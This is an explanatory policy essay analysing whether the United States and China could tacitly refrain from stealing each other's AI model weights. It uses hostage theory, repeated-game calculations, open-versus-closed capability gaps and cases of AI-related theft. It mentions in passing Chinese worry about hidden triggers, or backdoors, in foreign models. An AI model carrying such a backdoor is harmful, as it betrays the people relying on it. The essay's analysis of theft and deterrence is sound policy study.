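# Closed American and open Chinese AI models: can restraint on theft hold when only one side has secrets to lose?

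## What is the mutual-hostage argument for leaving each other's AI models alone?

A modern artificial intelligence (AI) model consists mainly of numbers called weights. During training, a developer runs the model over very large amounts of text and other data and adjusts the weights until the model's answers improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for limits on AI training, puts their number at hundreds of billions to trillions. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without repeating the training. The weights are stored as files, so a thief can copy them without removing the originals.

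A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights private and lets others use it only as a service. The American company Anthropic withheld its model Mythos even from public use so that hackers could not exploit it, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026). A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, even if the training data and code stay secret. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) lists two Chinese examples, DeepSeek-v4 and Kimi-K2.5, and two American ones, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4. Although American companies also release open-weight models, most of the strongest American models are closed, while many leading Chinese ones are open.

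Weight theft means copying a model's secret weights by intrusion, through an insider or through a supplier. A hypothetical example is a Chinese intelligence service breaking into Anthropic's servers and copying the Mythos files. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to a US congressional commission, Lohn (2026) argued that China has growing reasons to attempt it, partly because nobody in China can test a model that Anthropic does not release. He named no case of a successful theft.

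Distillation means training one model on another's answers without access to that model's weights, so an understanding about weights would not cover it. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, and Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet have made similar accusations against China. Lohn told the commission that it was uncertain whether American law on computer intrusion, copyright or economic espionage forbids the practice. Political debate often fails to separate distillation from the theft of weights. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, for instance, treats "distillation attacks" and chip smuggling as parts of a single Chinese campaign to steal American AI technology.

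### Promises without a court

Even if the two governments wanted to leave each other's weights alone, no court could penalize Washington or Beijing for breaking a promise about espionage, as it could a company for breaking a contract. The agreement would have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side keeps it because doing so is in its own interest. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* illustrates the difficulty with a farmer who promises to deliver rice next month at ten dollars a bushel, then gets an offer of twelve from someone else before the delivery date. If no court can enforce the deal, the farmer needs some reason besides the promise to sell at the original price.

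The understanding might also have to be tacit, reached without anyone signing or even saying anything. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1960) described tacit bargaining as adversaries watching and interpreting each other's behaviour, each knowing that the other is doing the same. He asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York with no agreed place or time. Most of his small, admittedly unscientific sample chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. People who cannot talk settle on whatever stands out. "Copy no weights" stands out in this way, while "copy only the older models" would leave both sides guessing which models counted as older.

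Tacit bargaining depends on each side seeing what the other does, and theft of weights can be hard to detect. A competent thief copies the files, leaves the originals in place and tries to leave no trace. Schelling noted that when nobody can observe whether a promise has been kept, the parties may have to tie it to something they can observe. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* raises the worry that, in AI agreements generally, a party that cheats undetected gains an edge over one that stays honest.

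### Hostages, and what they are worth to whom

In older societies, a ruler who did not trust his neighbour, and had no higher authority to appeal to, could demand the neighbour's son as a permanent hostage. Schelling argued that nuclear deterrence was the same institution on an enormous scale, with whole populations as the hostages. Neither side had to hold anyone physically, because its missiles could reach the other's citizens at home. Secret model weights would be hostages in the same way. They stay on their owner's servers, and they count as hostages only as long as the rival's spies have some prospect of reaching them.

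Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, states the condition precisely. In his model one party decides whether to trust another, who can then honour the trust or abuse it. Honouring it earns him R. Abusing it earns him more, T. If he has first put up a hostage worth K to himself, which he loses by cheating, he stays honest when

K > T − R.

A hostage deters cheating only if its value to the person who gave it (K) is greater than the extra profit from cheating (T − R). If cheating brings 10 and honesty 6, the hostage must be worth more than 4. For AI models, T − R is what China would gain by copying American weights, and K is what it would lose if the Americans copied Chinese weights in return. In Raub's simple version, the loss is certain. If the victim notices and answers only one theft in four, K has to be four times as large to have the same average effect.

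The deterrent is K, the hostage's value to the giver. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) brought hostages into the study of business contracts, and a later book by Williamson treated the hostage's value to the taker as a separate quantity. The example in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) runs roughly as follows, with illustrative figures. A supplier must spend 30 on equipment that is useless for any other customer, then 20 to make the goods. The buyer may cancel after the supplier has bought the equipment. They therefore set the price at 50, and the buyer pledges something worth 30, which the supplier keeps if the buyer cancels. The supplier breaks even either way. The buyer loses 30 by cancelling and pays 50 by accepting, so he accepts whenever the goods are worth more than 20 to him, which is exactly when they are worth making.

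For this to work, the supplier has to value the pledge as highly as the buyer does, because the pledge is his compensation if the buyer cancels. Williamson writes the buyer's value as h and the supplier's as αh, with α between 0 and 1. The result is efficient only if h equals the cost of the equipment and α equals 1. If α is lower, a cancelled order leaves the supplier short, so he will charge more to cover the risk.

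A pledge also tempts whoever holds it. A supplier who wants to keep the pledge may provoke the buyer into cancelling, or use a technicality to claim it. Williamson imagines a king who loves two daughters equally and must send one away to show that he can be relied on. He is better off sending the ugly one, because losing her would hurt him just as much and her hosts would have less reason to keep her. Friedman makes the same point with the rice example. A seller holding a cash deposit has a reason to break the deal and keep the money, but has no use for the buyer's eldest son.

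By this standard, the weights of a leading model are a poor hostage. Schelling's nuclear hostages fit the pattern of the unwanted princess because an attacker gains little by destroying a city. Copied weights, however, are a working product that a government might want even if nobody had wronged it.

This helps deterrence in one way and hurts it in another. It helps because a threat to steal back is easy to believe, since nobody would expect scruples about stealing useful software. Hostage-takers, by contrast, often don't carry out their threat once it has failed, because harming the hostage no longer achieves anything. Friedman tells how King Stephen of England held the young William Marshal to guarantee that the boy's father would surrender a castle. The father broke his word, but Stephen could not bring himself to kill the child.

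The drawback is that the promise not to steal first becomes hard to believe. Schelling pointed out that a threat of destruction deters only if it carries an implicit promise of safety for those who comply. If Beijing expects American spies to take whatever they can reach anyway, it gains nothing by holding back. Two countries with closed models would therefore leave each other alone only if each minded losing its own secrets more than it wanted the other's, and cared enough about the future to pass up a theft today.

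Schelling also argues that being vulnerable lets a party make believable promises. His example is the legal "right" of corporations to be sued, without which nobody would lend to them. On this view, a China with no secret weights is safer from theft but less able to strike a bargain about it.

### Has anyone proposed it?

A limited search found no government or author proposing that the United States and China leave each other's model weights alone. The two countries reached an agreement on commercial hacking in 2015, before any of these models existed. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but as of May 2026 The Star reported little further cooperation on AI. According to The Wire China, American media had named three AI topics for that month's summit between Xi and Donald Trump: unexpected behaviour of AI systems, autonomous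 weapons and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. Theft of weights was not among them, and neither government had confirmed the list.

Writers who favour cooperation have mostly written about subjects other than theft. The Wire China proposes joint work on governing open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026) wants safety reviews before models are released, beginning with an exchange of information about risks. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that a rule written now could hold because so few developers matter, and names three American and six Chinese ones. The R Street Institute, by contrast, advises Washington to hold talks but sign nothing.

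Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* comes closest to offering a template. It suggests informal understandings modeled on the 2024 nuclear statement. But that statement did not depend on mutual hostages. As Brookings describes it, each country thought the restraint wise for its own reasons and would have kept to it whatever the other did. It would be much harder to get countries to refrain from stealing model weights on that basis, because the theft is profitable.

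### The argument in steps

What follows is therefore a reconstruction. It applies the theory of hostages to an understanding that nobody is known to have offered.

1. No outside power can enforce a promise between the United States and China not to steal weights, so each will keep it only while keeping it pays. (Theoretical, given the plain fact that no such power exists.)
2. What makes keeping it pay is fear of retaliation in kind: a country that steals weights will have its own stolen. (Empirical. Theory shows that such a fear could work, but not that restraint depends on it.)
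3. A country can fear this only if it has secret weights whose loss would hurt. (Theoretical. It follows from what a hostage is.)
4. The leading American developers keep the weights of their best models secret, while leading Chinese developers publish theirs. (Empirical.)
5. So the fear is one-sided: American developers have a great deal to lose and Chinese developers little or nothing. (Theoretical as an inference, but the size of each side's loss is an empirical matter.)
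6. So China has no reason of this kind to hold back, and the restraint fails. (Theoretical, and only as good as the steps before it.)

The logic from 3 to 6 is hard to fault. A published model has neither of Williamson's values, because its developer has no secrecy left to lose and an American agency gains nothing by stealing what it can download. K in Raub's inequality therefore falls to zero, and any gain from theft, however small, is enough to make theft worthwhile.

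The second step looks weakest, because a government could respond to a theft of weights with trade measures, chip restrictions or sanctions, and Chinese openness would then matter much less. It is also unclear whether China is holding back at all. Lohn named no stolen weights, which fits with Chinese restraint but equally well with thefts that nobody has detected or made public, or with security that has so far been good enough. He also described Chinese motives as mixed, since Beijing blocks American AI services at home and worries about hidden triggers in foreign models.

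Chinese developers commonly published their best work in mid-2026, but that may change. MacCarthy wrote in July that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed. A company that publishes its models' weights can also still keep back its training data, its code and any unreleased models. Friedman argues that King Stephen misjudged what the boy was worth to his father, and Washington could similarly overestimate or underestimate how much China values its secrets.

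## What does each side have that the other could steal?

Washington has to know what secrets China has before it can judge how much China values them. Any list of those secrets starts with the model weights, followed by everything that went into making them.

### Whose weights are secret

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their strongest models but keep the weights private. In autumn 2026 those models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and Google's newly announced Gemini 4 Argon. May 2026 data from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, lists GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark as available only as services, without downloadable weights.

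American companies that publish model weights usually publish those of their weaker models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later. gpt-oss-120b scores 141 and GPT-5 scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from dozens of tests into one score. Anyone who wanted the weights of OpenAI's best model that week still had to steal them. Google likewise publishes the weights of Gemma but not Gemini, and Meta published Muse Glimmer in August 2026 but had kept Muse Spark closed.

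The leading Chinese open-weight developers give away their flagship models, including DeepSeek's V4-Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) counted more than a dozen Chinese organizations that release powerful open models. Researchers at these companies want credibility abroad, and their employers hope free models will bring in customers for paid services.

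Some Chinese weights are secret, however. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, publishes some models but offers the main ones behind its Doubao chatbot only as a service, and Alibaba has withheld the weights of several strong Qwen models. But Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's loudest defenders of closed models, published its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025.

### Kimi K3 and its eleven days of secrecy

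Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. In its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, the company called K3 its most capable model, admitted that it trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Until then, customers could use K3 only through Moonshot's own services. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July with a 47-page technical report, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*.

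K3's weights took up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *27th July 2026*), so they would fit on one portable drive. Seven providers were already selling access to the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, most of them at Moonshot's own price. A spy who copied the weights on 20 July would have had them only a week before their public release.

A thief would have gained more by breaking in before Moonshot AI announced K3. The company wrote that late in development an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on kernels, the small programs that make chips run a model's calculations efficiently. Moonshot therefore had a useful secret model for some time before the announcement. But it was going to publish the model anyway, so a thief could have gained only a head start.

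Moonshot still has a commercial interest in the weights it published. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) describes the licence as a modified version of the MIT licence, which lets people use software almost freely. The wording Willison quotes is stricter. A company that sells access to AI models, and whose group earns more than $20 million over twelve months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can use K3 commercially. Moonshot would lose income if a large company ignored that rule, but the company wouldn't have to steal anything, because the weights are already public.

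Moonshot also published much of the engineering. *Kimi K3*, by Diogenes / Oratis, lists six code repositories besides the weights. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains three of the published tools: fast kernels for the model's new design, a library that spreads the work evenly across many chips, and the system that ran millions of isolated virtual computers in which the model practised tasks. Moonshot withheld its complete training data and parts of the training process, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*.

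### What an open-weight developer still keeps

Developers of open-weight models seldom release the data, the intermediate states or the decisions behind them, according to the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026). Meinhardt and colleagues also found it uncommon for developers to share training data and code. *K2-Horizon* describes an exception that helps show how much is usually withheld. A group at a university in Abu Dhabi released six models with nearly everything that went into them. The final weights of the largest model take up 758 gigabytes, while the training data for the family take up 21.6 terabytes. The group also released 380 checkpoints, the logs of 58 training runs and 17 code repositories.

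The data are probably the most valuable of these items. Anyone can collect web pages, but choosing, cleaning and rewriting them takes skill and a lot of computing. The K2 Team generated about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of artificial training text, and says that open releases disclose the methods for building such data least often. An American agency could also use Moonshot's data to check whether the company trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable, as White House officials allege.

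Training code is more useful with a record of what failed. A full training run is so expensive that developers settle most choices beforehand through small experiments. A competitor who knew the results could skip the failed approaches, which the finished weights do not reveal.

Checkpoints are copies of a model's weights saved partway through training. They let researchers study how an ability develops or retrain the model from an earlier stage. They are useful but not essential to a thief who already has good models.

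In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks in simulated environments, such as a software project or a conversation with a customer. A checking program scores each result, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot created 51.2 million of these isolated environments across training and evaluation. It has published the software that runs them, but a competitor with only that software would still have to write the tasks and the checking programs. Moonshot also trained nine teacher models and combined what they had learned into K3. A developer can keep its teacher models secret by publishing only the combined model.

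Inference engineering, the methods for running a finished model quickly and cheaply, affects a developer's profit on each answer. Moonshot has given away much of this work. That leaves unreleased models, whose weights are the only ones an open-weight developer keeps secret. Even a company that publishes every model it finishes has a better one in training for most of the year.

### How far behind are the open models?

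Each side would look to steal what it does not already have, so the value of these secrets depends on which side is ahead. Epoch AI measures the capability gap by how long ago the best closed models were at the level of today's best open model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also published estimates. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, relied on outside data, while its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, used the institute's own tests of hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate for the same field.

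| Date | Source | Basis | Delay of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI | 3 months on average (about 7 points) |
| December 2025 | AISI | outside data | 4 to 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI, since January 2026 | 4 months on average (8 points) |
| July 2026 | AISI | hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | hacking index | 6 to 7 months |

The range in AISI's July figure comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from June 2026 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI puts less weight on the second result because it has few such networks. It had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released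 from January to September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But it warned that open models might not repeat the jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

All these figures compare open models with closed ones. This is a rough proxy for comparing China with the United States, because the best open models have mostly been Chinese and the best closed ones American. Epoch's May figure also predates both K3 and GPT-6 Astra.

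K3's results are mixed. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that it scored 57.1 on a general index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 59.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* cites a British test that found K3 far behind the leaders at hacking, and says it lags in mathematics too. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) takes the more favourable view that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich.

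The gap may well be larger than the general indexes suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public and private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost half. Its data were imperfect, and technical faults at the companies hosting the open models may have exaggerated the difference. If the correction held for 2026, Epoch's four-month gap would become nearly eight months. These comparisons also cannot include models that developers have not let anyone else test.

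### What the secrets are worth

To a first approximation, a thief who wants a model in order to use it gains

max(0, value of the stolen model − value of the best model he already has).

In Epoch's data for spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 158 and Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 152. A Chinese developer that stole GPT-5.5 would have moved up six points. An American developer that stole a secret Chinese model with a score of 152 would not have moved at all. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus, at 149, was no better than what an American agency could download for free. (The scores are uncertain by several points, so the ranking of the two Chinese models could be wrong.)

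American weights would also save a Chinese thief a great deal of computing. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a figure it labels speculative, and that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴. Stealing GPT-5 would therefore have saved about eleven times the computing that went into Kimi K2.5. The saving matters especially to companies that can't freely buy the best chips because of American export controls.

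The gain does not last, however. GPT-5 scored 150 when OpenAI released it in August 2025. By April 2026, Kimi K2.6, which scored 152, was free to download. Someone who stole GPT-5 on the day of its release would have had an advantage over the public for about eight months, and less over a developer with good unreleased models. To stay ahead, they would have had to steal again or use that time to speed up their own research.

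He would also have needed chips to run it. After K3's launch, Moonshot paused new subscriptions because it was short of computing power, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. A company in that position would have to run a stolen model on chips it already needs for its own customers. A military or intelligence service with fewer users would be less constrained.

The American owners could lose a great deal if their models were stolen. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's recurring revenue above $65 billion a year, and part of that depends on nobody else being able to offer the same model. The owners would also lose control over who uses a stolen model. A developer can block a customer who is planning an attack, but can't block anyone from using a copy on someone else's machines.

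A trailing Chinese developer risks less from American theft. It would still have its files, so the only harm would come from others having them too. A thief with a better model has little reason to use the stolen one, and the developer's customers would have no new reason to leave. The theft could still hurt if the thief gave the files away. If American spies published ByteDance's secret weights, they would gain nothing commercially, but every competitor in China could then run the model. In Williamson's terms, the weights are close to an ideal hostage because they are worth a lot to ByteDance and little to the Americans. It is less certain that ByteDance's loss would trouble the Chinese government.

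American agencies might also want to study a Chinese model, either to find its weaknesses or to learn what the Chinese armed forces can do with it. If the model is open, they can do most of this without stealing it, although a military version might differ from the public one.

Chinese methods for doing more with less computing could interest American companies too. At the developers' advertised prices, one of AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Prices can differ from the developers' own costs, and the cheaper models made less progress, but a difference that large probably reflects some real efficiency. Moonshot claims that K3's design and training methods made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor. American developers can read about many of these methods in the published reports, so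 only the unpublished ones would be worth stealing.

Apart from the models themselves, the most important Chinese secrets probably concern chips. Huawei's Ascend chips are China's main alternative to Nvidia's AI chips, and the less China can import, the more it depends on them. An American company with access to Nvidia's better products would gain little by copying an Ascend chip, but American officials would want to know how many working chips Huawei can obtain, because that would show them how well the export controls work. A design flaw would interest anyone planning to spy on Chinese data centres or disrupt them. Software that lets models run well on Chinese chips is valuable for the same reasons, and some of it is already public.

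China's exposure is therefore small but not zero, and much of it lies in industrial secrets that have nothing to do with weights.

### What thieves have actually taken

The best-documented theft of American AI secrets also concerned chips and data centres. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the US Justice Department, he took thousands of pages of confidential documents in 2022 and 2023 while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. The documents described Google's own AI chips, the hardware that connects them and the software that runs thousands of them as one supercomputer.

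The indictment says that Ding pasted text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. American law counts a theft as economic espionage if the thief intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government. The thief need not be acting on that government's orders, so the verdict does not establish that a Chinese agency sent Ding.

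The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an outside hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details of its technology from employees' discussions. He did not reach the systems where the company built and stored its models. OpenAI's executives believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

Model weights have also leaked. In February 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week the files were circulating on a public file-sharing network. The leak came from people who had permission to have the weights, and the model was not one of the strongest of its day.

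No government, court or developer appears to have publicly established that a state stole the weights of a leading closed model, but such a theft could have gone unreported. In April 2023, OpenAI told its staff about the intrusion but did not tell the public or the FBI, and outsiders learned of it from the press more than a year later. A developer that lost its weights might be just as quiet, and a government that discovered the theft might not want to reveal how it knew.

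American agencies have taken Chinese technology secrets too. In March 2014 Der Spiegel and The New York Times reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's servers and obtained the source code of some of its products. The agency wanted to learn about Huawei's links to the Chinese military and to spy on countries that bought its equipment. Those aims made the operation worthwhile even if American companies had no need for Huawei's designs.

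## What happens to the incentives when only one side has something to lose?

China has few secrets to lose, but the risk of losing them might still deter it from stealing American ones if it would gain little by doing so. A simple repeated game can show how the outcome depends on how China's loss compares with its gain.

In each period of, say, six months, both governments decide whether to steal the other's AI secrets. China gains g in every period when it steals and loses L in every period when America steals from it. If both hold back, neither gains or loses anything. China gives the next period a weight of d relative to the present one, where d is between 0 and 1. With d = 0.9, a gain of 10 in the next period counts as 9 today, and the same gain one period later counts as 8.1.

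Both governments refrain from stealing until one of them steals, after which both steal forever. Real governments might relent after a while, but restraint is easiest to sustain under this rule because no threat limited to theft could be more severe.

### When is the threat of theft enough?

If China never steals, it gets 0 in every period. If it steals today, it gains g before America can respond. From the next period onwards both sides steal, so China gets g − L each time. One unit in every period from the next one onwards is worth d + d² + d³ + …, which adds up to d/(1 − d). The total value of stealing is therefore

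g + d(g − L)/(1 − d),

and China holds back only if this is zero or less. Multiplying by 1 − d gives g − dg + dg − dL ≤ 0. The two middle terms cancel, which leaves

g ≤ dL.

The result is short because the gains and losses differ only in when they start. If China steals, it gains g in this period and every later one, but loses L only in the later ones. This one-period delay is why L is multiplied by d.

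Take g = 10 and d = 0.9, in arbitrary units. The table shows three values of L.

| China's loss per period (L) | dL | Total value of stealing | Extra penalty needed per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10.8 | −8 | none |
| 2 | 1.8 | +82 | 9.1 |
| 0 | 0 | +100 | 11.1 |

With L = 12, China holds back, though only just. With L = 2, it steals unless America adds a linked penalty, a cost in some other field such as trade. If that penalty costs China s in every period after a theft, the condition for holding back becomes g ≤ d(L + s), so s must be at least g/d − L. With g = 10 and d = 0.9, that is 10/0.9 − 2, or about 9.1.

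Patience can't make up for a low L. When L is 12, China holds back as long as d is at least 10/12, or about 0.83. When L is below 10, even a government that cared about the future as much as the present would steal, because d cannot exceed 1. When L is 0, it would steal for any gain, however small.

The game also refines the condition K > T − R, where K is the hostage's value to the side that gave it. In a repeated relationship, K is smaller than the damage from American theft, because China also keeps stealing after the understanding collapses. China therefore stands to lose d(L − g)/(1 − d). When L is 12, that is 18, more than the 10 it could gain by stealing today. When L is 2, it is −72, so China would be better off if the understanding collapsed.

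Even an understanding that prevents ordinary thefts can fail if one theft is valuable enough. Raub warns of a "golden opportunity", a chance to cheat so attractive that later punishment can't outweigh it. With L = 12, China would pass up ordinary thefts worth 10, but it would steal a model worth more than 18 even if that ended the understanding.

### A threat can be painless, or hard to believe

A low L means that American theft would not hurt China much. China might also doubt that the theft would happen, because America might gain nothing from it.

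Suppose China had a secret worth 12 to itself and nothing to the Americans, as ByteDance's closed weights might be. The fear of losing it would be enough to deter China from stealing if China were sure that America would retaliate. But America might well prefer to do nothing after a Chinese theft, because stealing the secret in return would cost money, could expose software flaws that American spies would rather save for another target, and might start a diplomatic quarrel. If China believes that America will carry out its threat with probability q, the condition for restraint becomes g ≤ qdL. With the same numbers, q has to be at least 0.93, so a one-in-ten chance that America would do nothing makes the theft worthwhile.

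Scruples can also prevent retaliation. In a footnote to *Reciprocity in International Relations*, Keohane (1986) gives the example of Shiite militants who hijacked an American airliner in June 1985. Many ethical doctrines would have forbidden the United States to seize innocent Shiites in return, even if this had led to an agreement. Spies are unlikely to have such scruples about software, but American companies could hardly sell a product that their government had stolen.

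China would believe a threat to steal other secrets but not mind it much. For example, American developers might want a Chinese company's unpublished methods for training models cheaply, but the company would keep using them after a theft and might lose little.

Publishing weights creates both problems, while the closed American models have neither. If America gained 1 by stealing and lost 30 when China stole, its condition for restraint would be 1 ≤ 0.9 × 30, which it easily meets. China would therefore be the side to abandon restraint.

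When only one side has secrets to steal, only the other side is tempted to cheat. Raub's model of trust, which he describes as a one-sided Prisoner's Dilemma, comes closer to this than the ordinary version, in which both players are tempted. In his main example, an employer considers paying to train an employee who might then leave for a better job. The employer can protect herself by not paying for the training, but an American developer can't prevent an attempted theft by withholding trust. It can improve its security, but China can still try to steal its model as long as the model is valuable.

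### What is an American promise worth to China?

Suppose America offers never to steal Chinese AI secrets if China never steals American ones. With L = 2, the promise saves China 2 per period, or 20 in total at d = 0.9. In return, China would give up thefts worth 10 per period, or 100 in total. No Chinese negotiator would accept that, even if the American promise were completely reliable.

If L were 12, the promise would be worth 120 and the exchange would make sense. China would break even by accepting the agreement at L = 10, but would keep it only if L were at least 11.1, because it could cheat for one period before being punished. Between those two values, China would sincerely want the agreement but still break it.

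These calculations also overstate the value of America's promise not to steal, because they assume that America would otherwise steal in every period. If America would rarely steal anyway, China would gain little from the promise.

Keohane's distinction between specific and diffuse reciprocity helps explain why this exchange fails. In specific reciprocity, particular partners exchange things of equal value. In diffuse reciprocity, equal value is less strictly required, and a partner may be a whole group. A mutual promise not to steal is the strictest form of specific reciprocity, since each side gives up the same act. But the exchange is unequal in value here because China would give up 10 to receive 2.

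Diffuse reciprocity doesn't require exchanges of equal value. America could hold back now and trust that China would return the favour eventually, perhaps in another field. Keohane says that norms of obligation are important to such arrangements, which last only while the group works well. Two governments that accuse each other of technology theft have little sense of mutual obligation and little working cooperation to rely on. A more promising idea is to keep the exchange specific but let America reward Chinese restraint, or punish Chinese theft, with measures in another area.

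### Borrowing a penalty from another field

The standard theory of these incentives comes from research on price-fixing. In *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, Bernheim and Whinston (1990) asked when companies can collude more easily if they compete in several markets rather than only one.

Suppose two companies both sell steel and cement. In steel, each could gain 10 by secretly undercutting the other, and the resulting price war would cost it 6, so an agreement to keep steel prices high would collapse. In cement, undercutting would gain 4 and the price war would cost 12, so that agreement would hold with 8 to spare. Now suppose that undercutting in either market starts a price war in both. A company that cheated in one market might as well cheat in the other, because the punishment is the same. Cheating in both would gain it 14 and cost it 18, so both agreements hold. Neubauer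 (1999) describes the companies as exporting "slack enforcement power" from one market to another.

However, combining markets helps sustain collusion only if the loss from cheating exceeds the gain in at least one of them. Neubauer notes that combining makes no difference if the companies and markets are identical. With two markets like steel, cheating would bring a gain of 20 and a loss of 12, so collusion would fail in both, as it would have in each alone.

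For model weights, linkage means finding a field in which America could hurt China more than its existing purposes require. Suppose America can impose a trade penalty costing China 15 a period. With L = 2, the condition for restraint is 10 ≤ 0.9 × (2 + 15), or 10 ≤ 15.3, which appears to hold by a wide margin.

But suppose that 8 of the 15 already serve to enforce another bargain, such as a promise by China to keep selling an essential mineral. China would gain 7.2 a period by breaking that promise, and a penalty of 8 is just enough to prevent it, since 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. That leaves 7 to protect the weights, less than the 9.1 that restraint requires. China would then do best to break both promises at once, and America would lose both its model weights and its supply of the mineral. China would gain 10 + 7.2 = 17.2 a period and lose only 15.3 from the full set of punishments.

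America could threaten the whole penalty of 15 in response to a theft of weights alone, but once it had imposed that penalty, it would have no threat left to protect the mineral supply. A single penalty can deter a country from breaking several promises only if it outweighs the gain from breaking all of them together. In this example, it would have to be 17.1.

A penalty that America already imposes deters theft even less. If America has cut off a product for other reasons, China goes without that product whether or not it steals. America could promise to restore the supply in return for restraint, and the promise might work, but that would be a reward.

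Some of this may be too pessimistic, because it treats every loss as equally painful. *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion* (Spagnolo, 1999) extended Bernheim and Whinston's analysis to companies for which poor results in one market change how much results in the others matter. The same could be true of a country. If existing restrictions have already removed China's easy alternatives, a further penalty that would once have done 7 units of harm might now do 10. The existing restrictions would still deter nothing themselves, but they would make the threat of new ones a stronger deterrent.

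### Which side could bear a quarrel longer?

Linkage also depends on who would suffer more from a dispute in the other field. Keohane and Nye (2012) argue in *Interdependence in World Politics*, a chapter from a 1977 book, that unequal dependence gives power to the side that would lose less from a change, because it can threaten to make that change. If secret weights were the only issue, America would be the more dependent side, since it needs Chinese restraint much more than China needs American restraint. Keohane and Nye expect a government in this position to move the dispute to a field where it is stronger.

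They also distinguish two kinds of dependence. Sensitivity is how much an outside change harms a country before it has changed its policies, and vulnerability is how much the change still harms it after it has. Two countries that each import 35 percent of their petroleum may be equally sensitive to a rise in its price. If only one of them can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable.

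In the early 1970s, heavy Soviet purchases of grain made American grain prices soar, so America was sensitive to Soviet demand. But if America had stopped selling to the Soviet Union, it could have stored the grain or given it away as aid. The main Soviet alternative to buying was to slaughter livestock and eat less meat. Keohane and Nye therefore see America as having been in the stronger position.

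The model keeps the penalty s constant forever, which assumes that China never adjusts. If China instead finds substitutes and its loss shrinks by a fifth each period, a sanction that is severe in its first year can still be far too weak to prevent theft. A penalty that starts at s is then worth ds/(1 − 0.8d) in total rather than ds/(1 − d). With L = 2, it would have to start at 25.5 to prevent theft, nearly three times the constant penalty of 9.1.

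China could also retaliate. Keohane and Nye warn that governments answer this sort of pressure with counterstrategies, sometimes violent ones. When the United States embargoed Japan in 1940 and 1941, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and the Philippines. The more dependent side may also be more willing to suffer, as North Vietnam was, or more united. American exporters who would lose sales from a trade penalty would lobby against it, and China could plausibly expect them to succeed.

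### Could America pay instead?

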